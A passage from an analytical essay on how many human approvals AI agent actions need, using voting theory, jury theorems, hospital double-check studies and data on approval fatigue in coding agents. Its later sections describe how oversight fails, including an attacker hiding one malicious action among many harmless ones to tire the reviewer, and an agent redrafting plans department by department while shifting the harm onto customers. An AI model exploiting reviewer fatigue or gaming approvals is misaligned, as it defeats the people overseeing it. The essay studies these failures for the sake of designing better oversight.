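Participants wanted lower thresholds when votes cost more and, with one tiny exception, higher thresholds when a bad outcome cost more. But the loss from a bad outcome had little effect when votes were expensive. Increasing that loss fivefold raised the average threshold by 0.88 when a vote cost 50 cents and by only 0.13 when a vote cost two dollars.

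When both costs rose together, from the top left of the table to the bottom right, the average fell from 2.78 to 2.31. In the model, all three combinations on that diagonal fall in the same middle category. Participants may have given more weight to a fee they were certain to pay than to a loss they might avoid. If managers do the same, they will set thresholds too low for actions where delay and mistakes both do serious harm.

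The study provides weaker evidence about which thresholds work best. Hoffer and Niederjohn report that groups with lower thresholds earned more, but their results include two average group profits above $150, the most that five people starting with $30 each could keep. The participants also disagreed about where to put a point, but never faced a proposal that would have harmed all of them.

### Harm to people without a vote

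External cost falls to zero at unanimity only if everyone the decision could harm has a vote. The seven households meet this condition, but the approvers of an AI action usually do not. Seven managers could unanimously let an agent delete dormant accounts, and a customer who lost ten years of photographs would have had no say. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) makes the same point about markets, where two parties can agree to a trade that imposes involuntary losses on others.

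Suppose an action does 30 units of harm to customers and none of the seven approvers takes it into account. Every total in the table rises by 30, so the best threshold at ordinary costs is still five. Requiring more approvals from people who overlook the harm doesn't protect customers. Adding one customer representative to the pool may not help, since five of the other six approvers can approve the action without the representative. Protecting customers requires either giving the representative a separate veto or making the company pay for the damage, which gives the managers a reason to consider it.

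Most approvers do consider people outside the company, if only because it is their job. An additional approver can then reduce harm by noticing a mistake that the others missed, whereas Buchanan and Tullock describe people protecting their own interests. Even unanimous approval does not eliminate the harm, because all seven approvers can miss the same mistake. For AI approvals, it therefore makes more sense to treat external cost as the expected harm from wrong approvals, whoever suffers it.

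### Harm from actions that never happen

In his 1998 foreword to Buchanan and Tullock's book, Robert Tollison recalls the criticism that its emphasis on unanimity would preserve the status quo. He calls this view shortsighted because the book inspired so much research on alternatives to ordinary majority voting. That is a good defence of the book's influence, but it doesn't answer the criticism. Suppose six members of a group would each gain £1,000 from a change and the seventh would lose £500. A unanimity rule lets the seventh block the change. If they do, nobody is harmed by a decision they opposed, but the group forgoes a net gain of £5,500.

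Buchanan and Tullock include this loss in the decision cost, as the value of "bargains that are never made", and they would expect the six to offer the seventh enough money to agree. In practice, the loss is easy to leave out, because a harmful action produces complaints and an incident report, while the benefits of a blocked action seldom appear in any record. If a hospital counted only its approvers' working hours as the decision cost of disconnecting a network, it would leave out the machines infected while the approvers deliberated, and would set the threshold too high.

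Guttman (1998), in *Unanimity and majority rule*, proposed judging voting rules by a different standard, the Kaldor-Hicks criterion (summarised in Dougherty, Edward and Ragan, 2013, *The Value of Formalism*). Under this criterion, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never do. The change worth £5,500 passes this test.

A defender of unanimity can reply that the winners should then actually pay. But *The Disunity of Unanimity* (2003) argues that bargaining costs can cause a unanimity rule to defeat a measure that every member favours in principle. Payment is even less practical for AI approvals, since a company would hardly let a customer pay a security officer to approve a refund.

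Majority rule is a strong choice if blocking a wanted action is as bad as taking an unwanted one. In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, Rae asked how many members of a community must agree before it imposes a policy on everyone. His answer, which Taylor (1969) proved in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, was that simple majority is the only threshold that minimises the chance that a typical member will support a motion the group rejects or oppose one it accepts. The proof assumes that members vote independently and that nobody knows their future preferences.

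If each member of a group of seven is equally likely to favour or oppose a motion, a member's chance of being on the losing side is 34% under a 4-of-7 rule, 38% under 5-of-7 and 49% under 7-of-7. Under 7-of-7, the losers are always people who wanted a motion that failed. Majority rule does better because the larger side always wins, which leaves fewer people disappointed.

This result weights both kinds of disappointment equally. Suppose instead that an opponent loses w times as much when an action goes ahead as a supporter loses when the group blocks it. The total loss is then smallest if the action goes ahead whenever there are more than w times as many supporters as opponents. In a group of seven, the best threshold is four if w is 1, five if w is 2 and six if w is 4. If being blocked is twice as bad as being overruled, w is ½ and the best threshold is three. The status quo objection is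 therefore strongest when waiting is harmful and mistakes are easy to undo, and much weaker when the action is irreversible.

When the threshold is below a majority, two separate groups can make contradictory decisions. In an example from Dougherty and colleagues, 43 of 100 voters pass a tax under a threshold of 40, and 45 others then repeal it. The economist Dennis Mueller therefore adds a fixed cost to every threshold of half the group or less. In the seven-person example with tripled decision costs, an added cost of more than seven units would make four approvals better than three.

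Dougherty and colleagues reply that a rule can prevent such reversals. Four of the nine justices on the US Supreme Court can take up a case, and the other five cannot undo that decision. An organisation could similarly let three of seven people disconnect a network without letting three others reconnect it.

### Requests that return after a refusal

The same paper questions whether unanimity protects people better than any other threshold, even if they care only about external costs. Dougherty and colleagues simulated 100 voters in three groups, one likely to gain from a proposal, one likely to lose and one in between. In a single vote, the average external cost was roughly constant for thresholds below 45 votes, fell sharply between 45 and 55, and was close to zero above that. Raising the threshold from 60 to 100 gave almost no further protection because the proposal was already almost certain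 to fail. The simulation extends earlier work that Dougherty and Edward also set out in their book *The Calculus of Consent and Constitutional Design*.

The results changed when a rejected proposal could return in an improved form. Higher thresholds then made the group wait for a version that harmed fewer people, but this took more rounds of discussion. The best threshold was 95 when proposals improved quickly and 82 when the improvements shrank from round to round, and it fell further when each round was more burdensome. An AI agent may be able to redraft a rejected plan in seconds, but people still have to read each new version, so faster agents do not necessarily reduce the burden of a high threshold.

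Redrafting can also increase the harm. In another simulation, each new version pleased half of the voters more and hurt the other half more. Thresholds between 40 and 50 led to larger external costs than lower ones because they delayed approval until a more harmful version. Something similar could happen if an agent planning a server migration redrafted its plan to win over one department after another by moving the outage into the hours when customers use the service, which would leave the customers worse off.

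In another simulated case, one group consistently underestimated its gains, so very high thresholds rejected many proposals that would have made everyone better off. The simulations show that such failures can happen, but not how often, because their settings are invented. If one of seven reviewers distrusts an agent and rejects everything it proposes, a 5-of-7 rule requires five approvals from the other six, and no action can pass under a 7-of-7 rule.

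## Calculating a threshold from error rates and response times

The seven-person example used invented cost formulas. An organisation can build its own cost curves by measuring or estimating how often approvers make each kind of mistake, how long they take to answer, and what mistakes and delays cost. Below, a *harmful* action is one that someone should stop, and a *sound* action is one that should go ahead.

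### Combining the approvers' errors

Suppose each approver says yes to an action with probability a, independently of the others. A k-of-n rule then passes the action with probability

P(k, n, a) = the sum, from i = k to n, of (n choose i) × aⁱ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here (n choose i) is the number of ways to pick i people from n, and each term is the chance that exactly i people say yes. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) use this formula in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* to study how organisations choose projects. They apply it separately to good and bad projects because approvers say yes to the two kinds at different rates.

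Suppose each approver accepts 20% of harmful actions and 90% of sound ones. A 2-of-2 rule then passes 4% of harmful actions (0.2 × 0.2) and 81% of sound ones (0.9 × 0.9). A 3-of-3 rule passes only 0.8% of harmful actions, but also only 73% of sound ones.

A 4-of-5 rule lets through fewer harmful actions and more sound ones than 3-of-3. Exactly four of the five approvers can say yes in five ways, and all five can say yes in one way, so a harmful action passes with probability 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵, or 0.7%. The same calculation for sound actions gives 92%. Fewer harmful actions pass because four people have to approve them instead of three, and more sound ones pass because a single mistaken refusal doesn't block them. However, two more people have to read each request.

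The weakest assumption here is that approvers' errors are independent. Similar information can affect approvers' effort as well as their errors. *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2024) shows in a model that similar information makes people more or less willing to cast a costly vote, depending on the threshold.

### The wait for the last approval needed

Suppose each person takes m = 30 minutes to answer on average, and that response times follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of an answer in the next minute stays the same however long the person has already taken. With five people working on a request, the first answer arrives after 30/5 = 6 minutes on average. Four people are then left, so the second takes another 30/4 = 7.5 minutes, the third another 10 and the fourth another 15. In general, the expected wait for the k-th answer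 is

W(k, n) = m × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1))

Getting four answers from five approvers takes 38.5 minutes, while getting three from three takes 55, because a 3-of-3 rule requires an answer from the slowest approver.

Computer engineers use the same quantity for jobs that are complete once any k of n servers finish their tasks. *Efficient Redundancy Techniques for Latency Reduction in Cloud Systems* (2015) adds the time a job spends in the queue. Queues also delay people, so an approver with forty requests waiting will be slower than the formula predicts. In some of the systems the paper analyses, the remaining tasks stop once the k-th finishes. An approval application could likewise withdraw a request from the fifth person's inbox once four have approved it.

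The formula assumes that everyone who answers says yes. If one of the first four refuses, a 4-of-5 rule has to wait for the fifth. With this delay included, sound actions that pass under 4-of-5 take about 47 minutes on average, which is still less than 55. The formula also treats response times as independent, which is wrong when the whole pool is asleep at the same time. A deadline would also change the figures, because failing to respond in time would count as an answer.

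### Expected loss

The expected loss from one request is

L = p × H × P(harmful action passes) + (1 − p) × B × P(sound action is refused) + c × W(k, n)

where:

- p is the share of proposed actions that are harmful
- H is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead
- B is the loss if a sound action is refused
- c is the cost of each hour of waiting, with W measured in hours.

The first term is the external cost, and the other two make up the decision cost. For simplicity, the formula counts waiting time toward the total even if the action is harmful, although delaying a harmful action does no damage.

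Suppose an AI agent asks to change the bank details a company uses to pay its suppliers. A fraudulent change costs £1,000, refusing a genuine one costs £10 in extra paperwork, and each hour of delay costs £1. A second agent asks to restart an online shop that seems to have stalled. An unnecessary restart loses £20 in orders, refusing a necessary one costs £100, and each hour of delay costs £50. In both cases, 5% of requests are harmful.

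| Rule | Harmful actions that pass | Sound actions that pass | Expected wait (minutes) | Loss per request, bank details | Loss per request, shop restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 100% | 100% | 0 | £50.00 | **£1.00** |
| 1-of-1 | 20% | 90% | 30 | £11.45 | £34.70 |
| 2-of-2 | 4% | 81% | 45 | £4.56 | £55.59 |
| 2-of-3 | 10% | 97% | 25 | £5.88 | £23.60 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.8% | 73% | 55 | £3.89 | £71.59 |
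| 3-of-4 | 2.7% | 95% | 32.5 | £2.40 | £32.08 |
| 1-of-5 | 67% | >99.9% | 6 | £33.72 | £5.67 |
| 2-of-5 | 26% | >99.9% | 13.5 | £13.37 | £11.56 |
| 3-of-5 | 6% | 99% | 23.5 | £3.37 | £20.45 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.7% | 92% | 38.5 | **£1.75** | £39.83 |
| 5-of-5 | 0.03% | 59% | 68.5 | £5.05 | £95.99 |

For the bank details, 4-of-5 is the best rule among pools of up to five approvers. With five approvers, raising the threshold from one to five cuts the external cost from £33.62 to 2p. The decision cost rises from 10p at a threshold of one to £1.42 at four, then jumps to £5.03 at five. This jump comes from honest mistakes. If five people each wrongly refuse one sound action in ten, at least one of them will refuse 41% of sound actions. Buchanan and Tullock attribute the steep rise near unanimity to bargaining, but nobody bargains in this example.

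The estimate of harm doesn't need to be precise. If the other figures stay the same, 4-of-5 remains the best rule for any H between about £370 and £11,300.

For the shop, letting the agent restart without approval has the lowest loss, at £1. The best rule that requires approval is 1-of-5, with a loss of £5.67. It saves 33p per request by stopping a third of unnecessary restarts, but the six-minute wait costs £5. Approval becomes worthwhile when H reaches about £305, and by £307 the best rule is already 2-of-5, so 1-of-5 is hardly ever the right choice for catching mistakes in this example. If an unnecessary restart cost £1,000, 3-of-5 would be best, but no rule would bring the loss below £23, since both mistakes and delay would then be expensive.

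The formula can also help organisations decide when to relax human approval as an agent proves reliable, as Bengio and colleagues suggest. For the bank details, the threshold falls from 4-of-5 to 3-of-5 when fewer than about 1.9% of requests are harmful, and to 2-of-5 below about 0.12%. Approval stops being worthwhile at about 0.03%. However, an organisation would need to see roughly 10,000 requests without a harmful one to be 95% confident that the rate was that low, and a new version of the agent would make the old record less informative.

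### The approvers' own time

The formula leaves out the cost of reviewers' time. Suppose everyone in the pool reads every request and their time costs £30 an hour. For the bank details, 4-of-5 is then best only if reading takes less than about 1.3 minutes per person. Between 1.3 and 2.2 minutes the best rule is 3-of-4, and above 2.2 minutes it is 2-of-2. If a proper check takes more than about five minutes per person, the company would lose less by refusing all requests, at an average loss of £9.50 each, than by reviewing them.

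In Sah and Stiglitz's model, the best committee size and the best threshold also both fall when each extra member costs more, and the size falls more than the threshold. In the example, the pool shrinks from five to two and the threshold falls from four to two.

They also compare committees, in which everyone reviews each project, with two arrangements in which people review it in turn. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes to the next level only if the previous one approves it, and every level must approve. In a *polyarchy*, a project goes to the next person only if the previous one rejects it, and one approval is enough. A hierarchy has the same error rates as an n-of-n rule, and a polyarchy has the same error rates as a 1-of-n rule, but both use less of the reviewers' time.

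With three approvers and 5% of requests harmful, a hierarchy needs an average of 2.6 reviews per request, compared with three for a committee. The reduction is small because most requests are sound and go through all three approvers. The hierarchy is also slower, since three people answering one after another take 90 minutes to approve a request, compared with 55 if they all start at once. Sequential approval makes more sense if the first reviewer rejects most requests.

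A polyarchy, in which one approval is enough, needs only 1.2 reviews on average, but it lets through 49% of harmful actions. An employee who takes a rejected request from manager to manager until one approves it has created a polyarchy, even if the organisation's official rule is different.

### How much each answer should count

Another way to find the best threshold is to calculate the odds that a request is sound, given a particular set of answers. For the bank details, there are 19 sound requests for every harmful one. Approvers say yes to 90% of sound requests and 20% of harmful ones, so each yes multiplies the odds that a request is sound by 4.5. They say no to 10% of sound requests and 80% of harmful ones, so each no divides those odds by eight.

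After four approvals and one refusal, the odds are 19 × 4.5⁴ ÷ 8, or about 974 to 1. Going ahead then has an expected harm of about £1, while refusing would lose about £10, so the change should go ahead. After three approvals and two refusals, the odds are 27 to 1. The expected harm is then £36, which is more than refusing would lose, so the company should refuse. The best threshold in a pool of five is therefore four, before counting the cost of waiting.

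Waiting costs can change the threshold. For the shop, the same reasoning gives a threshold of two, but the second approval takes another 7.5 minutes on average. That delay costs £6.25, far more than the mistakes the second approval prevents.

Sah and Stiglitz use this kind of comparison to show that the threshold should rise as harmful proposals become more common or more damaging. A simple majority is best if approvers are equally prone to both errors and approving everything would, on average, produce no net gain or loss. They also show that when the pool grows, the threshold should grow too, but by less than the number of people added.

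Suppose each approver judges both harmful and sound actions correctly 80% of the time. A yes and a no cancel out, so only the margin between them matters. With the costs from the bank-details example, approvals must outnumber refusals by at least three in any pool with an odd number of members. The threshold is therefore 4 of 5, 6 of 9 or 12 of 21, and the share who must agree falls from 80% to 57% as the pool grows. A policy requiring 80% of reviewers to agree in every team would be too strict for the larger ones. *Are qualified majority rules special?* likewise relates the best special majority to the group's size, its members' ability and any prior bias towards the status quo.

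These models suit routine approvals fairly well. They assume that members want the same thing and differ only in judgement, which is roughly true of two people checking a supplier's bank details. It is less true of department heads deciding on a release, who may hold out for concessions. Sah and Stiglitz also assume that members pass on only a yes or a no. This reasonably describes people pressing buttons in an approval application, but it leaves out any concerns they explain to each other by phone.

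### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for having more people decide is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that it applies to majority votes between two options. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches certainty. When each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 90% of the time with three voters, 94% with five and 97% with seven.

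If voters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes a majority vote less accurate. This can happen with AI approvals even when approvers are good at the job overall, because an attacker may design a harmful request to look ordinary. Suppose each approver passes 60% of such requests. A majority of five passes 68% of them, which is worse than relying on one person. A 4-of-5 rule passes 34%, so a higher threshold can protect against requests that fool most approvers.

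*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that the theorem's two assumptions are in tension, because what makes voters competent can also make them less independent. For example, if a company trains all its approvers from the same fraud manual, each may catch more fraud, but they will all tend to miss whatever the manual leaves out.

The theorem also treats both mistakes as equally serious and leaves out the cost of voting. Sah and Stiglitz point out that if reviews were free, an organisation could get almost perfect decisions by adding more and more people. In their model, a large enough committee achieves this accuracy if the share of members who must approve is higher than the rate at which members pass bad projects and lower than the rate at which they pass good ones. For the approvers above, that is any share between 20% and 90%.

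### Approvers who are better than others

A k-of-n rule counts everyone's answer equally. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives the best rule for a committee of fixed size in a more general setting. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich explain that a committee can always reach the best decision by weighting each member's opinion according to competence. The rule also has to reflect how common each situation is and how much harm each mistake does.

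Suppose the pool for bank details consists of a fraud specialist and two ordinary approvers. The specialist passes only 5% of harmful requests and, like the others, 90% of sound ones. Her approval multiplies the odds that a request is sound by 18, almost as much as the 20 from two ordinary approvals. A change should therefore go ahead if she and at least one of the others approve it. This rule loses £1.94 per request, excluding the cost of waiting, compared with £2.67 for 3-of-3 and £3.07 for 2-of-3.

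An organisation can write that as two requirements, one approval from the specialist and one from the other pool. Sah and Stiglitz note more generally that splitting a committee into two, each with its own threshold, can do at least as well as the best single threshold. They suggest that organisations may still prefer simple rules because a complicated rule that suits current conditions may work badly when conditions change. The two-requirement rule depends on the specialist being available and being better than her colleagues. If she has seen only ten harmful requests, the company can't know whether she misses 5% or 20%.

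### Approvers who allow for each other's votes

All these calculations assume that people vote according to their own judgement of the action. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows what can happen if they vote strategically instead. When a jury must be unanimous to convict, one juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who leans towards innocence may reason that if her vote matters, everyone else disagrees with her and she is probably mistaken, so she votes to convict.

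The same can happen under a 5-of-5 rule for bank details. An approver who finds a request suspicious knows that her refusal matters only if the other four approve. Four approvals and one doubt put the odds at 974 to 1 that the request is sound, so she should approve it. But if everyone overrides their doubts, the other four approvals are very weak evidence, and she should trust her own judgement.

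If approvers know the error rates and care about the same losses, each will approve about 20% of the requests that look harmful to them. This outcome is stable because no one can do better by changing how they vote.

| Rule | How people vote | Harmful actions that pass | Sound actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-of-5 | By their own judgement | 0.7% | 8% |
| 5-of-5 | By their own judgement | 0.03% | 41% |
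| 5-of-5 | Strategically | 0.6% | 34% |
| 12-of-12 | Strategically | 1.0% | 38% |

When approvers vote strategically, a 5-of-5 rule is almost as likely as a 4-of-5 rule to let a harmful action through, and it still refuses four times as many sound ones. Requiring twelve approvals instead of five makes both errors more common. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found the same for juries. A unanimity rule can produce many errors of both kinds, and the chance of convicting an innocent defendant can rise with jury size.

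Under a 4-of-5 rule, an approver has no such reason to ignore her doubts. Her refusal decides the outcome only if exactly three of the other four approve. With three approvals and two refusals, the company should turn the request down, so she should refuse. In this example, approvers also have no reason to ignore their doubts under 3-of-3, but they do under 5-of-5 because that rule blocks requests that four approvals would justify.

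Sah and Stiglitz reach a more reassuring conclusion about strategic behaviour. In their model, members who approve more than half of good projects and fewer than half of bad ones should follow their own judgement, whatever the others do. But their proof compares following one's judgement only with acting against it. It leaves out the option of members approving a project regardless of their judgement, which causes the trouble under unanimity.

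*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) suggests that people can behave as if they had calculated the odds that their vote is decisive, though few people on a support rota will actually do so. The experiment put people in groups of three or six, required either a majority or unanimity to convict, and allowed some groups to talk before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. The theory explained individual votes well but predicted the groups' decisions less accurately.

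Unanimity also does better if a split vote isn't final. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds mistrials and communication between jurors to the model. It identifies conditions under which jurors do best to vote honestly, and shows that unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule under those conditions.

An approval system can copy the mistrial by allowing an action only if all three approvers say yes, refusing it only if all three say no, and otherwise sending the request to three new people. With the error rates used above and honest votes, 1.5% of harmful actions and 99.9% of sound ones would eventually pass, and a sound request would need 1.4 panels on average. An ordinary 3-of-3 rule passes only 73% of sound actions, but it also lets through about half as many harmful ones. Repeating the vote also requires enough people to form a second panel, because asking the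 same three again would mostly produce the same answers unless they had talked or received new information.

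## Checking that a second approver adds a second check

The formula for a k-of-n rule counts every approver as a separate check on the action. But approvers may all rely on the same summary, make less effort because colleagues are also checking, follow whoever answered first, or stop reading carefully after dozens of requests in a day. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the log will show four approvals even if only one of the four people checked the action properly.

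### What a shared judgement costs

The approvers in the bank-details example each pass 20% of harmful requests and 90% of sound ones. Suppose that with probability 0.3 all five share one judgement, perhaps because they all believe the agent's account of why a supplier has changed banks, and that otherwise they judge separately. A 4-of-5 rule then passes a harmful request with probability

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.0067 = 0.065

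That is 6.5% instead of 0.7%. The share of sound requests that pass falls only from 92% to 91%, so a company that hears only complaints about refusals would not notice the difference.

| Rule | Harmful actions that pass, separate judgements | Harmful actions that pass, judgement shared 30% of the time | Loss per request, separate | Loss per request, shared 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 20% | 20% | £11.45 | £11.45 |
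| 2-of-2 | 4% | 8.8% | £4.56 | £6.70 |
| 3-of-4 | 2.7% | 7.9% | £2.40 | £5.13 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.7% | 6.5% | £1.75 | £4.70 |
| 5-of-5 | 0.03% | 6.0% | £5.05 | £7.16 |

Nearly all of the 6.5% comes from the first term, which does not depend on the number of approvers. Even if the company required a hundred approvals, 6% of harmful requests would still pass. The 4-of-5 rule remains the best in the table, but two approvers who judge separately cost the company slightly less than five who share a judgement 30% of the time. Cutting the probability of a shared judgement from 0.3 to 0.1 would reduce the loss under 4-of-5 from £4.70 to £2.74, which no change of threshold could do.

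The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration. An organisation can estimate its own figure by planting harmful requests as test cases and counting how often both approvers miss the same one. If each approver misses 20% of them and their errors are independent, both should miss the same request 4% of the time. If both miss it 8.8% of the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.3, as in the example.

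### Effort when somebody else is also checking

Psychologists call it *social loafing* when people put less effort into a task in a team than they would alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) cites experiments in which people clapped more quietly, or pulled less hard on a rope, when others were doing the same. Loafing is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the other members perform well, and when members duplicate one another's work, as approvers do by design. If loafing led two approvers to pass 45% of harmful requests each, a 2-of-2 rule would pass 20%, no better than one careful approver.

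Some studies of people monitoring a machine at the same time found losses on that scale. In two aviation studies that Cymek reviews, pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. The researchers suspected loafing but had not measured effort. Later studies tracked how often people cross-checked automated decisions in a chemical plant and found that they checked less when they had a partner. In one of these studies, the number of decisions that at least one partner checked did not differ significantly from the number that a person working alone checked.

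Cymek's own two experiments were on people who inspect one after the other. In each, about 60 participants searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E. They moved a small window over an image to sharpen it, which let Cymek record how much of it they looked at and for how long. Only a tenth of the images contained an E. About a third of participants worked alone, and the rest believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. Their computers were not connected, and Cymek combined the pairs' results afterwards.

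In the first experiment, second inspectors did not see what the first had marked, and neither inspector made less effort than people working alone. Solo inspectors found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%. Two independent inspectors who each find 40% should together find 64%, so the pairs did slightly better than independence would predict. The pairs also raised more false alarms, three per 320 images compared with 1.6 for solo inspectors.

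In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks that seemed to come from the first. Cymek scripted the marks to be correct for the first three-quarters of the images and absent from the last quarter, as if a reliable colleague had lost concentration. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, first inspectors 8.9 and solo inspectors 7.6. The solo time did not differ significantly from either of the others. The gap within pairs may therefore come as much from first inspectors working harder, because a colleague would see their marks, as from second inspectors working less. In the last quarter, pairs found 67% of the targets and solo inspectors 36%. With only about 20 people in each group, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate drop in effort.

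Cymek counted a target as found if either member of the pair marked it. For approvals, this corresponds to a 2-of-2 rule, under which either person can block the action. Under a 2-of-5 rule, one approver who spots a problem may be unable to stop the action, so a second approver adds less protection.

Loafing was clearer in some other experiments. People spent less time checking a document and missed more errors when they followed a highly reliable colleague, but not when they followed a less reliable one. In a simulated chemical plant where participants had two other tasks, second checkers made much less effort if they saw a reliable partner's ratings, but not if they worked without seeing them. The pairs in that plant still found more defects than individuals.

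A good first approver can therefore weaken the second check. Under a 2-of-2 rule, if half the time the second approver accepts the first one's yes without checking, 12% of harmful requests pass instead of 4%. An agent that is nearly always right may have the same effect as a reliable colleague, since there is some evidence that people also put in less effort when they work with machines.

### Double-checks on hospital wards

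Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a high-risk drug before a patient receives it. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) found little evidence on whether this reduces errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed thirteen studies and still found the evidence insufficient. Of the three good-quality studies, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no significant link, and the third reported only how often nurses did the checks. None of the thirteen measured harm to patients.

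*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) describes the classic comparison of single- and double-checking, which covered about 129,000 doses on three wards for older patients. The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with a single check and 2.12 with double-checking, a 29% reduction. A second nurse who independently caught 80% of the errors would have cut the rate to about 0.6. The researchers who ran the comparison doubted that the observed difference was large enough to matter clinically. They relied partly on voluntary incident reports, so they probably missed many errors under both systems.

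An observational study at a children's hospital in Sydney shows how a policy can lead a second person to sign off without doing a separate check. In 2016, observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Hospital policy called for independent checks, in which the second nurse verifies the drug and the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. A check is *primed* if the first nurse shares details that could influence the second, such as the drug's name.

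The policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of them, a primed check for 3,296, and an incomplete check or none for the other 231. The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. These rates are high because the researchers counted every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except timing errors. After they adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and wards, double-checking was still not significantly associated with errors.

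Independent checks were too rare for the study to show whether they work. More than nine in ten doses had two nurses' names against them, but only one in a hundred had received the check that the policy described. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time on average, or about 133 hours a day across the hospital.

Results were better when nurses could choose whether to have a second check. The policy left double-checking optional for 1,577 doses, and nurses asked for it in about a quarter of cases. There were 29 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 37 without, a difference that remained significant after adjustment. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, so they may have been asking when they felt unsure, which is when a colleague is most useful. Because nurses decided for themselves, those who asked may also have been more careful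 and made fewer errors anyway.

Ward conditions explain many of the missing and superficial checks. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Some nurses also skip the check deliberately when they think the risk is low or trust the colleague who prepared the drug, and junior nurses may hesitate to question senior ones. An approver on a support rota faces several of these pressures and can approve an action quickly by pressing a button.

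People who do double-checks tend to believe in them. Schwappach and colleagues surveyed 274 cancer nurses in three Swiss hospitals, and 92% thought the added safety justified the resources. But 45% agreed that two people sometimes make the same mistake during a double-check, and 28% said the check was often a superficial routine. Only 15% said they sometimes relied too much on the second person, while 30% said their colleagues did. So asking approvers whether their reviews are thorough will reveal little.

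### How often people approve an agent's requests

The evidence on AI approvals comes mostly from coding agents, which can ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, by default asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Users approved 93% of requests, according to an earlier Anthropic figure cited in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. By August 2026 they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

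A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands. Some users also skip the requests altogether. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom.

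The share of dangerous commands that people stop is more informative. Hyrax, a software blog, reports an Anthropic test in which people blocked dangerous commands on 143 of 1,053 occasions, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the comparison when it made the classifier-based mode the default for most plans. Fatigue is a plausible reason for the decline, but the blog does not say whether the same people and similar commands appeared early and late in sessions.

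If approvers are that inattentive, adding more of them achieves very little. A person who blocks 13.6% of dangerous commands passes 86.4%. Five such people under a 4-of-5 rule would pass 86.0%, even if they judged independently. A 5-of-5 rule would take five people's time and still pass 48%, which is worse than the classifier.

### Attention as a limited resource

Extra approvals can also use up reviewers' attention and make each approval less reliable. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, with each request using some of it. In the simulation, an automated guard decides which of 125 actions the reviewer sees. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. Each further request lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%.

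When every action went to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. That fell to 42% when only 64% of actions were sent, because the reviewer was less tired when checking the ones that mattered. Both figures are high partly because Turan filled the set with hard cases and considered two-thirds of its actions dangerous. He points out that the benefit of sending fewer requests follows from the pattern of fatigue he assumed, which he did not measure in real people.

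An attacker can exploit this pattern by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the guard passes 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions produce 44 requests, 19 more than the reviewer can handle reliably. The malicious action then gets through about 40% of the time. If the guard passes on only 26% of routine actions, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer begins to tire.

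The same assumptions show how a higher threshold could make a team less safe. Suppose five approvers receive 100 requests a day. If the company sends each request to one person, each approver reads 20 and nobody tires. If it requires four of the five to approve and all five read everything, each reads 100. From the 65th request onwards, each approver catches only one harmful action in five, so 74% of harmful actions still get the four approvals they need. Real approvers make mistakes even when fresh, so one approver would not catch everything, but a company that makes each person read five times as much should expect to lose some of the benefit of the extra votes.

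Turan also tested whether reviewers agree on what counts as risky by having three language-model personas, not people, label the 125 actions. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. If human approvers differ in the same way, someone who wants a doubtful action approved under a 2-of-5 rule would have a better chance by asking the two most pragmatic people in the pool. Closer attention would not fix that, because the approvers would be applying different standards, so the organisation has to specify what they should refuse.

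### Getting separate judgements

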